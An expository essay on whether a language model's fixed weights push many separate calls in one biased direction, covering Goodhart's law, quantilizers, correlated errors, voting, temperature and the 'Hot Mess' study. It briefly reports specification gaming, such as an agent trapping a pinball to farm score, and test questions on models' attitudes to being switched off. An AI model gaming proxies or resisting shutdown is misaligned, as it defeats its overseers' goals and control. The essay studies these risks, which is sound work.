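# Fixed model weights as a source of consistent bias across many calls

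## One model called many times, and the claim about it

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Its response to any input depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Developers often use a model for a long job by splitting the job into small steps and running the model once per step. Each run, with one input and one output, is a call. Every call uses the same weights, so a tendency that training left in them is present at every step. The question is whether this alone can bias all the steps in the same direction, so that a thousand small steps, none of them extreme, add up to a large shift in a direction nobody chose.

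### A job in many calls

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives a clean example of such a job. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The team used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves, and handed each move to separate calls of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. A scaffold, the program that calls the model repeatedly and passes text between calls, copied the new position into the following call. It also collected at least three answers for every move, accepted one only when it led every rival by three votes, and discarded answers that ran too long or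 broke the required format. The system finished the puzzle without a mistake.

Two things differ from call to call in a job like this, the context and the random sampling of the output. The context is everything the model reads in a call, including instructions, the task, documents and earlier outputs. The model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of that text, and sampling draws one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature sets how spread out the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely continuation. Meyerson and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their votes, which leaves fairly little to chance.

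The weights do not differ. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described the arrangement there in a comment that Willison (2024) reposted on his blog: every server loads the same file from a frozen copy, and the file never changes. (A company can still put a new model behind an old product name, and then the job no longer runs on one set of weights.)

The model also retains nothing from one call to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". A chat seems continuous because the software resends the earlier messages every time. The thousandth call in a job therefore has access to the first only through what the scaffold carries forward, which in the Hanoi job was one position and one move.

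### Goodhart's law and mild optimization

Every move in the Tower of Hanoi is right or wrong. Most tasks have no such clear test, so developers steer the model by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a score from human raters. According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking the goal when it is strongly optimized. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It lists four mechanisms, two of which are relevant to steps that optimize only mildly. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the highest-scoring option probably owes part of its score to error. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases unlike any in which the proxy tracked the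 goal, and this may not show up under weak optimization. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that optimizing the proxy stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail (more very large values) than the proxy's error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

An obvious response is to optimize the proxy less hard. The reference entry *Mild optimization* illustrates this with an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, does so and stops, instead of covering the galaxies in pink cars to make sure. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the idea precise with a design she named the quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top tenth or the top hundredth.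 Taylor proved that with the top tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times that of drawing from the ordinary distribution, whatever the harms turn out to be.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. The agents that maximized the proxy gamed it in all three. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it bouncing there. Quantilizers beat the maximizers in every task. Only the strictest quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of human players, and only in one task. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that mildness is worthwhile, because a uniform limit on optimization weakens an agent's planning everywhere.

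Carey's quantilizers ranked whole episodes of play, so the limit applied to the episode as a unit. When a job is split into a thousand calls, it is tempting to limit each step instead, but the worry is that the added risk then compounds across steps. MIRI already conceded in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, in each of two games a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. An ordinary player names numbers at random and goes above 0.875 in both games once in 64 tries. A quantilizer that picks from the top eighth does so every time. If some harm occurs only when both numbers are that high, the quantilizer makes it 64 times as likely, although a top-eighth rule might suggest a factor of eight. If the harm required numbers that high in all of a thousand games, the factor would be eight to the thousandth power.

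One remedy is to apply the limit to the whole plan. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes drawing each action based on those already drawn, which keeps the total within bounds even when the actions interact. But calls cannot do this if they have no access to one another.

The reply to the worry is that mild steps compound only if they push the same way. If the second game is changed so that low numbers score, the quantilizer names something like 0.94 and then something like 0.06. The sum is about 1, which is what the ordinary player gets on average. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* measures the amount of optimization by how far the new distribution of outcomes diverges from the old one. On that measure the selection is as strong as before, because each top-eighth choice contributes three bits (three halvings of the possibilities) whichever end it favours.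 In a more practical sense the optimization is weaker, because selection hardly moves the sum from where it would have been otherwise, whereas it moved the sum a lot in the first version. Where the harm merely adds up from step to step, without depending on the combination of choices, separate top-eighth choices keep the total harm within a factor of eight of the ordinary player's.

### The claim and its terms

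Something must therefore make the steps push in the same direction. The claim under examination is that the weights do this by themselves, because they are the same in every call. The steps would not need to share a goal, or to read what the other steps had done and continue in the same direction, though either could also align them. Many small, mildly optimized steps would then add up to one strong push towards a result that no part of the system aims at.

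Stated loosely, the claim is hard to disprove, so its terms need definitions. For example, an archive might hold a thousand undated letters, with each call reading one letter and returning a year. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the average deviation of the outputs from a stated target, here the true years. It doesn't imply prejudice, and it can't be measured without a target. Variance is the scatter of the outputs around their own average. A context effect is the part of a deviation that changes with the context; old-fashioned spelling might make the model date one letter too early but not affect the next. If a thousand calls share some of their errors, their average is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent calls, called the effective number of calls.

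A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, whether or not a goal lies behind it. For example, OpenAI's models acquired a habit of mentioning goblins, which we can call a disposition without supposing that the models had a goal involving goblins. To have a goal, a system must select its actions for an outcome, so that it tries another route when one is blocked. Suppose the archive hires a checker who corrects late dates. A model with only a disposition to date items late would keep returning late years for the checker to correct, but a model with the goal of making the collection look younger would find another way to get late dates into the catalogue. Memory is information that one call leaves behind and another call reads, either in a notes file or in text that the scaffold passes along. Weights are not memory in this sense, because calls don't change them.

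With these definitions, the claim can be false. Suppose the model dates the thousand letters three years too late on average. If deleting a sentence from the shared instructions removes the error, that sentence caused at least part of it. If each call saw the previous date and stayed close to it, the cause may be memory. If a model with quite different weights dates the letters equally late, the cause may be the letters themselves or text that both models trained on. The average error might also be close to zero, with some letters dated too early and others too late, in which case there is no common direction to explain.

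### What two calls can share

When people say that two outputs come from "the same AI", they can mean several different things. *The Pando Problem*, an essay named after an aspen grove with a single root system, contrasts treating each conversation as an individual with treating all conversations on the same weights as one individual. It helps to distinguish more than these two meanings when tracing a bias.

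| What two calls may share | What it means | In the Hanoi job |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both outputs come from exactly the same trained numbers | Yes, throughout |
| Context | Both calls read some of the same text | Yes, the strategy |
| Activations | Both outputs depend on the same intermediate results, which the model computes as it reads | Yes, among the votes on one move |
| Memory | Both calls use a common store, such as searchable notes | No store; only a position and a move pass on |
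| Reward | During training, one score adjusted the weights for both outputs | No training during the job |
| Role in training | Both calls belong to a kind of task that training treated alike, such as writing code as opposed to criticizing it | Yes, one kind of task |

Each row is a possible source of consistency, but the claim is only about the weights. It doesn't cover a job that mixes two models trained further from the same base model, because their weights are not identical.

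The rows are not all competing explanations, however. Reward and role in training may explain how a disposition got into the weights, but training is over before a job starts, so they can affect the calls only through the weights. Shared activations add little, because in the usual kind of model they result from the same weights reading the same opening text. The remaining alternatives while a job runs are context and memory, and both are hard to remove. Nearly every scaffold repeats some instructions in every call. Role in training also weakens the claim in one respect, because the same weights can carry different dispositions for writing code and reviewing it if the model can tell the two tasks apart.

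### Two kinds of consistency

Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times for the year of a battle fought in 1642, and it answers 1643 every time. This is cross-sample consistency, where repeated runs on the same input give the same answer, right or wrong. The model may still be right about every other battle, or early as often as late. A second model dates every event too late, sometimes by two years and sometimes by nine, and rarely gives the same answer twice. This is cross-context consistency, where different inputs push the output in the same direction. Asking the second model repeatedly about one battle would show mostly scatter, and its bias toward late dates would become obvious only across many battles.

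Cross-sample consistency is the easier of the two to define and test. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all agree with it in meaning. The definition applies to one question at a time, so a high count of such errors would not show whether they lean in the same direction.

Shared weights do not guarantee that a model will repeat its errors on the same inputs. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice over the same 10,000 randomly chosen Hanoi moves, no move went wrong in both runs. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors. If the weights and the position determined which moves fail, most of those errors would have recurred in the second run, whereas independent errors would overlap in about one such pair of runs in a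 hundred. On the full puzzle, however, when the team also counted long answers, more moves got two wrong answers in their first two votes than independence predicts, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The claim about a common direction depends on cross-context consistency, which fixed weights do not guarantee. A rule that rounds every year to the nearest ten always turns 1847 into 1850, so its cross-sample consistency is perfect. But it also turns 1853 into 1850, and over many letters the early and late errors nearly cancel. A rule that replaces the last digit with zero is just as fixed, but it turns 1847 into 1840 and 1853 into 1850. It never dates a letter too late, and it dates a large collection about four and a half years too early on average.

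## How small biases add up over many steps

The digit-replacing rule is an easy case because its errors all go in the same direction. A language model usually errs in both directions, and the average of its errors may be small compared with their spread. Whether that average matters depends on how fast it adds up compared with everything else that affects the result.

### Drift and scatter

Suppose a builder splits a large project into 10,000 small tasks, has a model estimate the hours of labour for each task in a separate call, and adds up the estimates. Let Y be the deviation of one estimate from the hours the task really takes, counted as positive when the estimate is too high:

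Y = μ + c + ε

Here μ is the bias common to all contexts. The context effect c, which here depends on the task description, averages zero over many contexts and has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of τ. The sampling noise ε also averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ.

Over N steps, μ contributes Nμ to the total, because it is the same in every step. The context effects and the noise partly cancel. If they are independent from call to call, their variances add up, so the total has a variance of N(τ² + σ²) and a standard deviation of √N·√(τ² + σ²). We can call Nμ the drift and this standard deviation the scatter. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the scatter grows only with its square root. They are equal when

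N = (τ² + σ²) / μ²

If μ is 0.05 hours (three minutes), τ is 0.3 hours and σ is one hour, the crossover is at 1.09 / 0.0025 = 436 steps. Over all 10,000 tasks, the drift is 500 hours and the scatter is about 104 hours.

The bias is almost invisible in a single step. If the deviations follow a bell curve, one estimate is too high about 52% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 50%. The total is too high in 84% of projects with 436 tasks, and in all but about one in a million projects with 10,000. An inspector who compared fifty estimates with the real hours would be trying to detect an average error of three minutes with a standard error of nine. The inspector would need about 1,700 comparisons for the bias to reach the customary threshold of two standard errors.

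The crossover varies with the inverse square of μ. A bias of 18 seconds instead of three minutes would need 43,600 steps to match the scatter, so after 10,000 steps the accumulated bias would still be smaller than the scatter. The formula holds whatever the source of μ, so a drift alone does not show that the bias comes from the weights.

### When every step reads the same prompt

So far every call had its own context effect. Suppose instead that the whole effect comes from instructions included in every call, such as one to allow for delays. Then c is the same in all 10,000 calls, and its contribution to the total grows in proportion to N, as μ's does. That contribution has a standard deviation of 10,000 × 0.3 = 3,000 hours, six times the drift from μ.

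| Steps | Drift from μ (hours) | Scatter if each step has its own context effect | Scatter if all steps share one context effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 5 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 436 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 132 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 104 | 3,002 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,044 | 300,002 |

The last column shows how much the total would vary if the builder had written a different prompt. With any one prompt, the job looks very consistent. For example, if the instructions happen to lower each estimate by 0.3 hours, the total comes out 2,500 hours too low, give or take 100. Someone who saw only this job might conclude that the model strongly tends to underestimate, although across contexts it tends to overestimate slightly. A shared prompt can therefore make errors more consistent than the weights alone would, and adding steps does not change this, because both effects grow at the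 same rate.

Adding prompts helps. If the builder divides the tasks evenly among K independently written prompts, the context effects contribute a standard deviation of Nτ/√K, which falls below the drift once K exceeds τ²/μ², or 36. Most real scaffolds are somewhere in between, because their calls share only part of the context. But even if the standing instructions account for only a tenth of the variance of c, they contribute a standard deviation of 949 hours over the whole job, nearly twice the drift.

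The weights are responsible for c as well as μ, because a prompt has an effect only through the weights that process it. But a new prompt could reverse c and would not change μ, so only μ counts as cross-context consistency.

### The effective number of calls

Calls that share a context effect have correlated deviations. Let s² be the variance of one call and ρ the correlation between any two. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of their average for right-or-wrong answers, and the same steps work for hours. The sum of N calls contains N variances of s² and N(N−1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by N² gives

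variance of the average = s²(1 + (N−1)ρ) / N

For independent calls this would be s²/N, which shrinks towards zero. For correlated calls it shrinks only to ρs². Dividing s² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of calls:

effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, calculates that eight attempts at a mathematics problem with ρ = 0.3 count as 2.6 independent attempts. At that correlation, no number of attempts counts as more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculate that at ρ = 0.1 the tenth call adds about 0.25 of an independent call, and the hundredth adds less than 0.01. They also show that when the correlation varies between pairs, the formula still holds with the average correlation in place of ρ.

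In the builder's job with one shared context effect, ρ is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about 0.083, and the 10,000 calls count as twelve independent calls. This is the same result as the 3,000 hours of scatter, expressed as a number of calls.

None of these formulas include the bias μ, because correlation measures whether deviations from the average rise and fall together, and a constant bias doesn't change those deviations. A model could overestimate every task by three minutes with no correlation between its calls. The effective number would then be the full 10,000, and the average would be very precise but still three minutes too high. A low correlation is therefore no evidence that a model is unbiased, and a high correlation does not show the direction of its bias.

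### One question or many

Calls that cannot read one another are not necessarily independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tempting mistake of this kind about voters, since people who never speak to each other still err together if they saw the same misleading evidence. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists similar common causes for language models, including shared training data, biases from later training, and prompts that anchor every answer in the same place.

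Whether these causes produce a correlation depends on what is held fixed. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, illustrates this with judges in a criminal court. If we fix a particular case, including its evidence, its deliberations and even the temperature of the room, one judge's error gives no further information about another's, so the votes are independent. But when the case is picked at random, an error by the first judge means the evidence was probably misleading, so the second judge is more likely to be wrong too.

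Repeated calls on one prompt are independent, because only the random draw differs. Suppose the model answers a question wrongly 95% of the time. After one wrong answer, the chance that the next is wrong is still 95%, so the answers usually agree even though they are independent. Errors are correlated only when averaged over questions, because a wrong answer then suggests that the question is hard, which makes another wrong answer more likely.

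Bay and Yearick measured the correlation between answers both for a single prompt and for an average over questions. For the single prompt, they used a public log in which a Meta model with about a billion parameters had answered 500 competition problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and they attribute a correlation of about 0.0007 to such changes. For the average over questions, they used logs of two larger Meta models with 10,000 answers per problem, and found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61. At those correlations, 10,000 answers to one problem are worth about two independent answers for estimating the model's score on the whole test, though all 10,000 count for estimating how often it solves that problem.

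Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found even less independent information in repeated judgments. They had seven models judge whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item under each of three versions of the prompt. On the part of the test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten judgments provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical method that assumes independent judgments underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, because unanimous wrong judgments looked the same as accurate ones.

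Estimating the correlation between errors requires several problems. Nitarach estimated it separately for each problem in a mathematics competition, got a negative number all nineteen times, and concluded that high-temperature sampling had already removed any correlation. But for N attempts at one problem, his formula always gives −1/(N−1), whatever the answers were. This is −0.5 for three attempts and −0.143 for eight, the values he reports. His competition scores may still show that varying the prompts didn't help, but the negative correlations are not evidence of that.

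The same limit applies to measuring μ. Ten thousand calls on one of the builder's prompts would measure μ + c to within about 0.01 hours but leave μ uncertain by 0.3 hours, because c is fixed for that prompt. But μ is constant only for a fixed model. If one picks the model at random as well as the question, the bias of the chosen weights becomes another common cause of correlation between calls to the same model.

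### What happens under majority voting

Developers often take a majority vote among calls instead of adding their outputs, and a shared bias then has a different effect. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the exact condition for two-way choices. Let p be the probability that one call is right on a question, given everything the calls have in common on that question. As the number of calls grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, so the majority ends up right if p is above one half and wrong if it is below. The vote's error rate therefore approaches the proportion of questions on which p is below one half. If the shared causes never push p below one half, the error rate approaches zero, and those causes only slow the vote's progress towards the right answer.

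You cannot tell from the effective number of calls which of these applies. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time on average. The first is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. The second is right 82.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 45% on the remaining fifth. The correlation between two calls is 0.12 for both models, so any number of calls is equivalent to at most about 8.3 independent ones. Voting over a few hundred calls makes the first model almost perfect, even on its harder half, but the second model stays wrong on a fifth of the questions however many calls are added.

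Aksu also proves that in the Gaussian copula, a common model of correlation, any positive correlation creates a floor. The proof relies on the model's assumption that there is always some probability of shared circumstances bad enough to mislead most of the voters. Real tasks may not have such circumstances, but Dietrich gives a reason they are hard to rule out. Strong agreement shows that p is close to one or zero, and only someone who already knows the right answer can tell which.

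Whether a mild bias harms the result of a large vote therefore depends on whether it pushes each call's chance of being right below 50%. A large vote removes the harm if the bias lowers that chance from 70% to 65%, but makes the wrong answer nearly certain if the bias lowers it from 52% to 47%. In the builder's sum, the three minutes from each task add to the total whether the task was easy or borderline.

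With more than two possible answers, the most common one can win without a majority. Bay and Yearick found that the small model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the 500 competition problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%, because the wrong answers were scattered. The floor on the error rate was therefore 55% instead of 80%. The model is weak by current standards, so these percentages don't carry over to current models. Scattered errors still split the vote, though, and a bias toward the same wrong answer removes that advantage.

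### Which effects add up

Deviations add up to a drift of Nμ only if they are of one kind and push the same total in the same direction. If the builder's model also writes letters to suppliers that are slightly too formal and picks paint that is slightly too dark, neither deviation adds to the overestimate of labour.

If the bias at each of N steps is represented by an arrow of length b, and the arrows are laid end to end, the squared length of the total is Nb² plus b² times the cosine of the angle between the arrows for every ordered pair of different steps. The total has length Nb if all the arrows point in the same direction, because every cosine is then one. For unrelated directions, the cosines average zero and the typical length is only b√N. With b = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, biases in unrelated directions typically add up to 5, far below the scatter of 104, compared with 500 for biases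 in the same direction.

If the biases partly agree in direction, with an average cosine of a, the squared length of their sum is b²N(1 + (N−1)a), the same form as the variance of correlated calls. An average cosine of just 0.01 gives a length of about 50 after 10,000 steps, which is ten times the length for unrelated directions and a tenth of the length for full agreement. In a long enough job, even a slight common direction therefore adds more than the unrelated parts. The scatter would still hide the bias in this example, because it is twice as large.

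Errors add up item by item in a counting task. In a simulation, Zhang and Martinez gave a classifier a 15% chance of accepting an item it should reject and a 10% chance of rejecting one it should accept, with 30% of the items truly positive. Over 10,000 items, it would wrongly accept 1,050 and wrongly reject 300 on average, so the count of positives would be 750 too high. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of that overcount is about 36, and the average overcount exceeds the standard deviation after 23 items.

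This example also shows that μ depends on the collection as well as the weights. With the same two error rates, if 60% of the items are positive, the wrong acceptances and wrong rejections balance and the bias is zero. If 90% are positive, the count is 750 too low. Because the same error rates can make the total too high in one job and too low in another, any claim about a model's bias has to specify the range of contexts over which the bias is averaged.

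Errors in a long proof do not add in this way, because one invalid step ruins the proof and a second error in the opposite direction doesn't repair it. Aksu's rule for such chains is that the probabilities of being right multiply if the errors are independent, so a hundred steps that are each right 99% of the time give a correct proof about 37% of the time. It would help here if the calls erred together. If all the errors fell in the same few proofs, 99% of the proofs would be correct, but if no two errors fell in the same proof, none might be. The Hanoi puzzle is similar, leaving aside how one move affects the next, because a wrong move to the right does not make up for an earlier wrong move to the left.

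## What sampling randomness removes and what it leaves

At a fixed temperature, the sampling noise ε in the builder's sum averages to zero by definition and leaves the bias μ unchanged. But μ can change with temperature, so the builder might hope that a higher temperature would remove the bias.

### A mild preference at different temperatures

A language model scores each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. With two possible tokens, this raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. Suppose a model answers "yes" 55% of the time and "no" 45% of the time at temperature 1, so the odds of "yes" are 1.22. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 1.22², or 1.49, and the model answers "yes" about 60% of the time. At temperature 2 they become the square root of 1.22, and "yes" drops to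 52.5%.

| Temperature | Share of "yes" | Average surplus of "yes" over "no" in 10,000 calls | Calls needed for the surplus to equal its scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.5% | 501 | 397 |
| 1 | 55% | 1,000 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 1,980 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 7,630 | 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 10,000 | No scatter |

No temperature reverses the preference, because odds above one stay above one when raised to any positive power. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 weakens the preference, so it takes about 400 calls instead of about 100 to match the random scatter. At 0.1, the setting for most of the Hanoi votes, a preference that is 55/45 at temperature 1 would be 88/12.

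Majority voting strengthens a preference much as lowering the temperature does. In a majority vote over five calls at temperature 1, "yes" wins 59% of the time, nearly as often as a single call returns it at half the temperature. With 1,001 calls, it wins 99.9% of the time. A developer who removes randomness to make a system more reliable may therefore also make it give a slightly preferred answer almost every time.

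Across a collection of questions, changing the temperature can change which answer is more common overall. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has a 51% chance of answering "yes" on 60% of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and otherwise answers "no". It then answers "yes" 38.6% of the time overall. At temperature 0 it always gives the more likely answer, so it answers "yes" 60% of the time. The more likely answer to each question is the same at both temperatures, but temperature 0 treats a 51% chance the same as an 80% chance. μ therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights and the collection of contexts.

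### Longer outputs

When a question has more than two possible answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 can reverse the direction of the average error. For a task that takes ten hours, the builder's model at temperature 1 might answer nine hours 40% of the time, ten hours 30% of the time and fourteen hours 30% of the time. Its average estimate would be 10.8 hours, which is too high, but at temperature 0 it would always answer nine hours, which is too low.

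In an answer of many tokens, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so temperature 0 can produce a conclusion that the model reaches less than half the time at temperature 1. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model starts its answer with "Although" 55% of the time and "Yes" 45% of the time. Answers that start with "Although" reject the proposal in 60% of cases, and answers that start with "Yes" always accept it, so the model accepts the proposal 67% of the time. At temperature 0, it writes "Although", takes the more likely continuation and rejects the proposal every time.

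Temperature 0 picks the most likely token at each point, which may not lead to the most likely answer or even the most likely conclusion. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering has many points where its reasoning could branch. Its behaviour at one temperature doesn't predict which way its conclusions will lean at another, so the lean has to be measured at each temperature.

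### Temperature zero in practice

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different text. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition in fast software depends on the shape of the batch. A request's scores can therefore depend slightly on the other requests in its batch. When the two highest-scoring tokens nearly tie, that slight difference can change which one is chosen. In an example in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the model chooses "butter" instead of "eggs" because of a small numerical difference, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

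Rounding alone does not fully explain the variation, because the same additions in the same order give the same result. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab found that the computation is often repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes the company's test of this explanation. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family produced 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0, and the texts first differed at around the 103rd token. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

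Repeated runs of a prompt do not always diverge. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one prompt run in five different batch arrangements. Only one arrangement changed the output, starting at the 58th token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times on two small models. At temperature 0, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs was 0.24 for one model and 0.09 for the other. At temperature 0.7, it was about 0.99 for both. Her measure counts any change of wording, so a ratio near one could mean that the model gave the same answer every time in different words.

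These differences mean that the same weights can produce different outputs. They are unlikely to remove a shared bias, because there is no obvious reason for a rounding difference to favour early dates over late ones. A rounding difference acts more like a small extra random draw when two tokens are nearly tied.

### Bias and variance for a fixed model

The most direct attempt to measure how much of a model's error comes from randomness is *The Hot Mess of AI* by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic's research fellowship programme. They studied whether capable models would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues instead kept the trained model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same task,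 as happens in a job of many calls.

For each question, they separated the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The target is the correct answer. For their main results, they measured both parts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They got similar results with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the probabilities and the correct answer. They defined error-incoherence as the variance summed over all questions, divided by the error summed over all questions. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors on every run and 1 if its average answer is always correct and all its error comes from variation between runs.

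Suppose a model answers a question with two options and picks the wrong one with probability w. The Brier error is then 2w, the bias² is 2w² and the variance is 2w(1−w), so the incoherence is 1−w. A model that is wrong 90% of the time on such a question has an incoherence of 0.1, and one that is wrong 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, all current in summer 2025. The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their attitudes to things like being switched off, among other tasks. They also tried to fix 500 reported problems in real software (SWE-bench), where the researchers based the error on which of the project's automatic tests the repaired code failed. The researchers ran each question or problem at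 least 30 times. A check with 100 runs per question suggested that 30 were enough for stable averages over all questions, though not necessarily for individual questions.

Some of the variation between runs came from differences in the prompt rather than from sampling. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt included a few solved examples before the question, and the researchers used ten different sets of examples with three runs each, so any effect of the examples counted as variance. In a job that repeats one set of examples in every call, that effect would be constant and would add up, like the effect of the builder's shared prompt. For such a job, the published figures for these two tests overstate the incoherence. The switch-off questions don't have this problem, because the researchers sampled the same prompt 30 times.

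### Longer reasoning and larger models

Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and computed each group's incoherence. Incoherence rose with length on every kind of task, although the starting level and the slope differed between models. In one of the most variable cases, a question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run.

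Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Telling the models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced the incoherence of every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger reasoning budget gives models more chance to backtrack and correct errors, but could not confirm this.

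The results for larger models were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest group, where the results were noisy. The team also trained small models, with between 47,000 and five million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. On average, the larger models headed more accurately for the right point, but their individual paths still scattered around it.

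In one survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. The entities that ranked higher in intelligence tended to rank lower in coherence. This has little bearing on a shared bias, because the raters judged whether an entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals, not whether its errors repeat.

### Averaging many answers

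In the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of averaging many calls, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 32. The variance of these averages fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, while the bias stayed the same. The variance formula predicts this for independent calls on one question. Averaging 32 answers removes about 97% of the variance but none of the bias, so bias makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

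The result supports part of the claim about fixed weights. Repeated sampling on a question approaches an average answer, which can be wrong. More samples make this error easier to see but don't reduce it. However, the error may differ between questions, and the average answer to the next question may be wrong in the opposite direction.

Averaging is also not always possible. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually cannot reset the situation to try again, so the variance of its actions tends to accumulate instead of cancelling.

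They also divide bias into the model's average deviation from its training objective and the deviation of that objective from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was small in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they worry that it would dominate when developers train on a poor proxy, because more capable models reduce the other errors. Bias could therefore make up a much larger share of the error in a task guided by human ratings than in a science exam.

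### Criticism and a change of name

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects that incoherence is a ratio, so it does not measure the size of the bias. A model with very little bias and somewhat more variance scores as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives one answer to everything scores as perfectly coherent. He sees no reason to take a high incoherence score as reassurance that a model won't consistently work against people's interests.

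Suppose someone sampled many estimates from the builder's model for each task description. The variance would be σ² = 1, and the average bias² would be μ² + τ² = 0.0025 + 0.09, so the incoherence would be 1/1.0925, or 0.915. With no common bias, it would be 1/1.09, or 0.917. The two scores are almost the same, but over 10,000 tasks the first model would overestimate the total by 500 hours on average, while the second would be right on average.

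The score misses the drift because a bias of three minutes is tiny next to the scatter of a single estimate, and because squaring removes the sign, so an estimate that is too high on one question and one that is too low on another contribute equally. *The Hot Mess of AI* measures bias on each question separately and does not test whether the biases share a direction. A high incoherence score therefore does not count against the claim about fixed weights, and a low score would not establish it.

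RobertM also thinks the paper emphasizes the wrong results on scale. In Google's Gemma3 family, for example, incoherence fell as models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. He adds that the small models trained to imitate an optimizer were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about whether a capable model would tend to pursue the wrong thing.

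The correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent answers may be solid, but it does not establish that additional steps make a given model less consistent. Comparing runs on the same question holds its difficulty constant, but a long argument may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. Answers from long runs would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. Causation could also run the other way, if a model reasons for longer on runs where it is already alternating between two answers.

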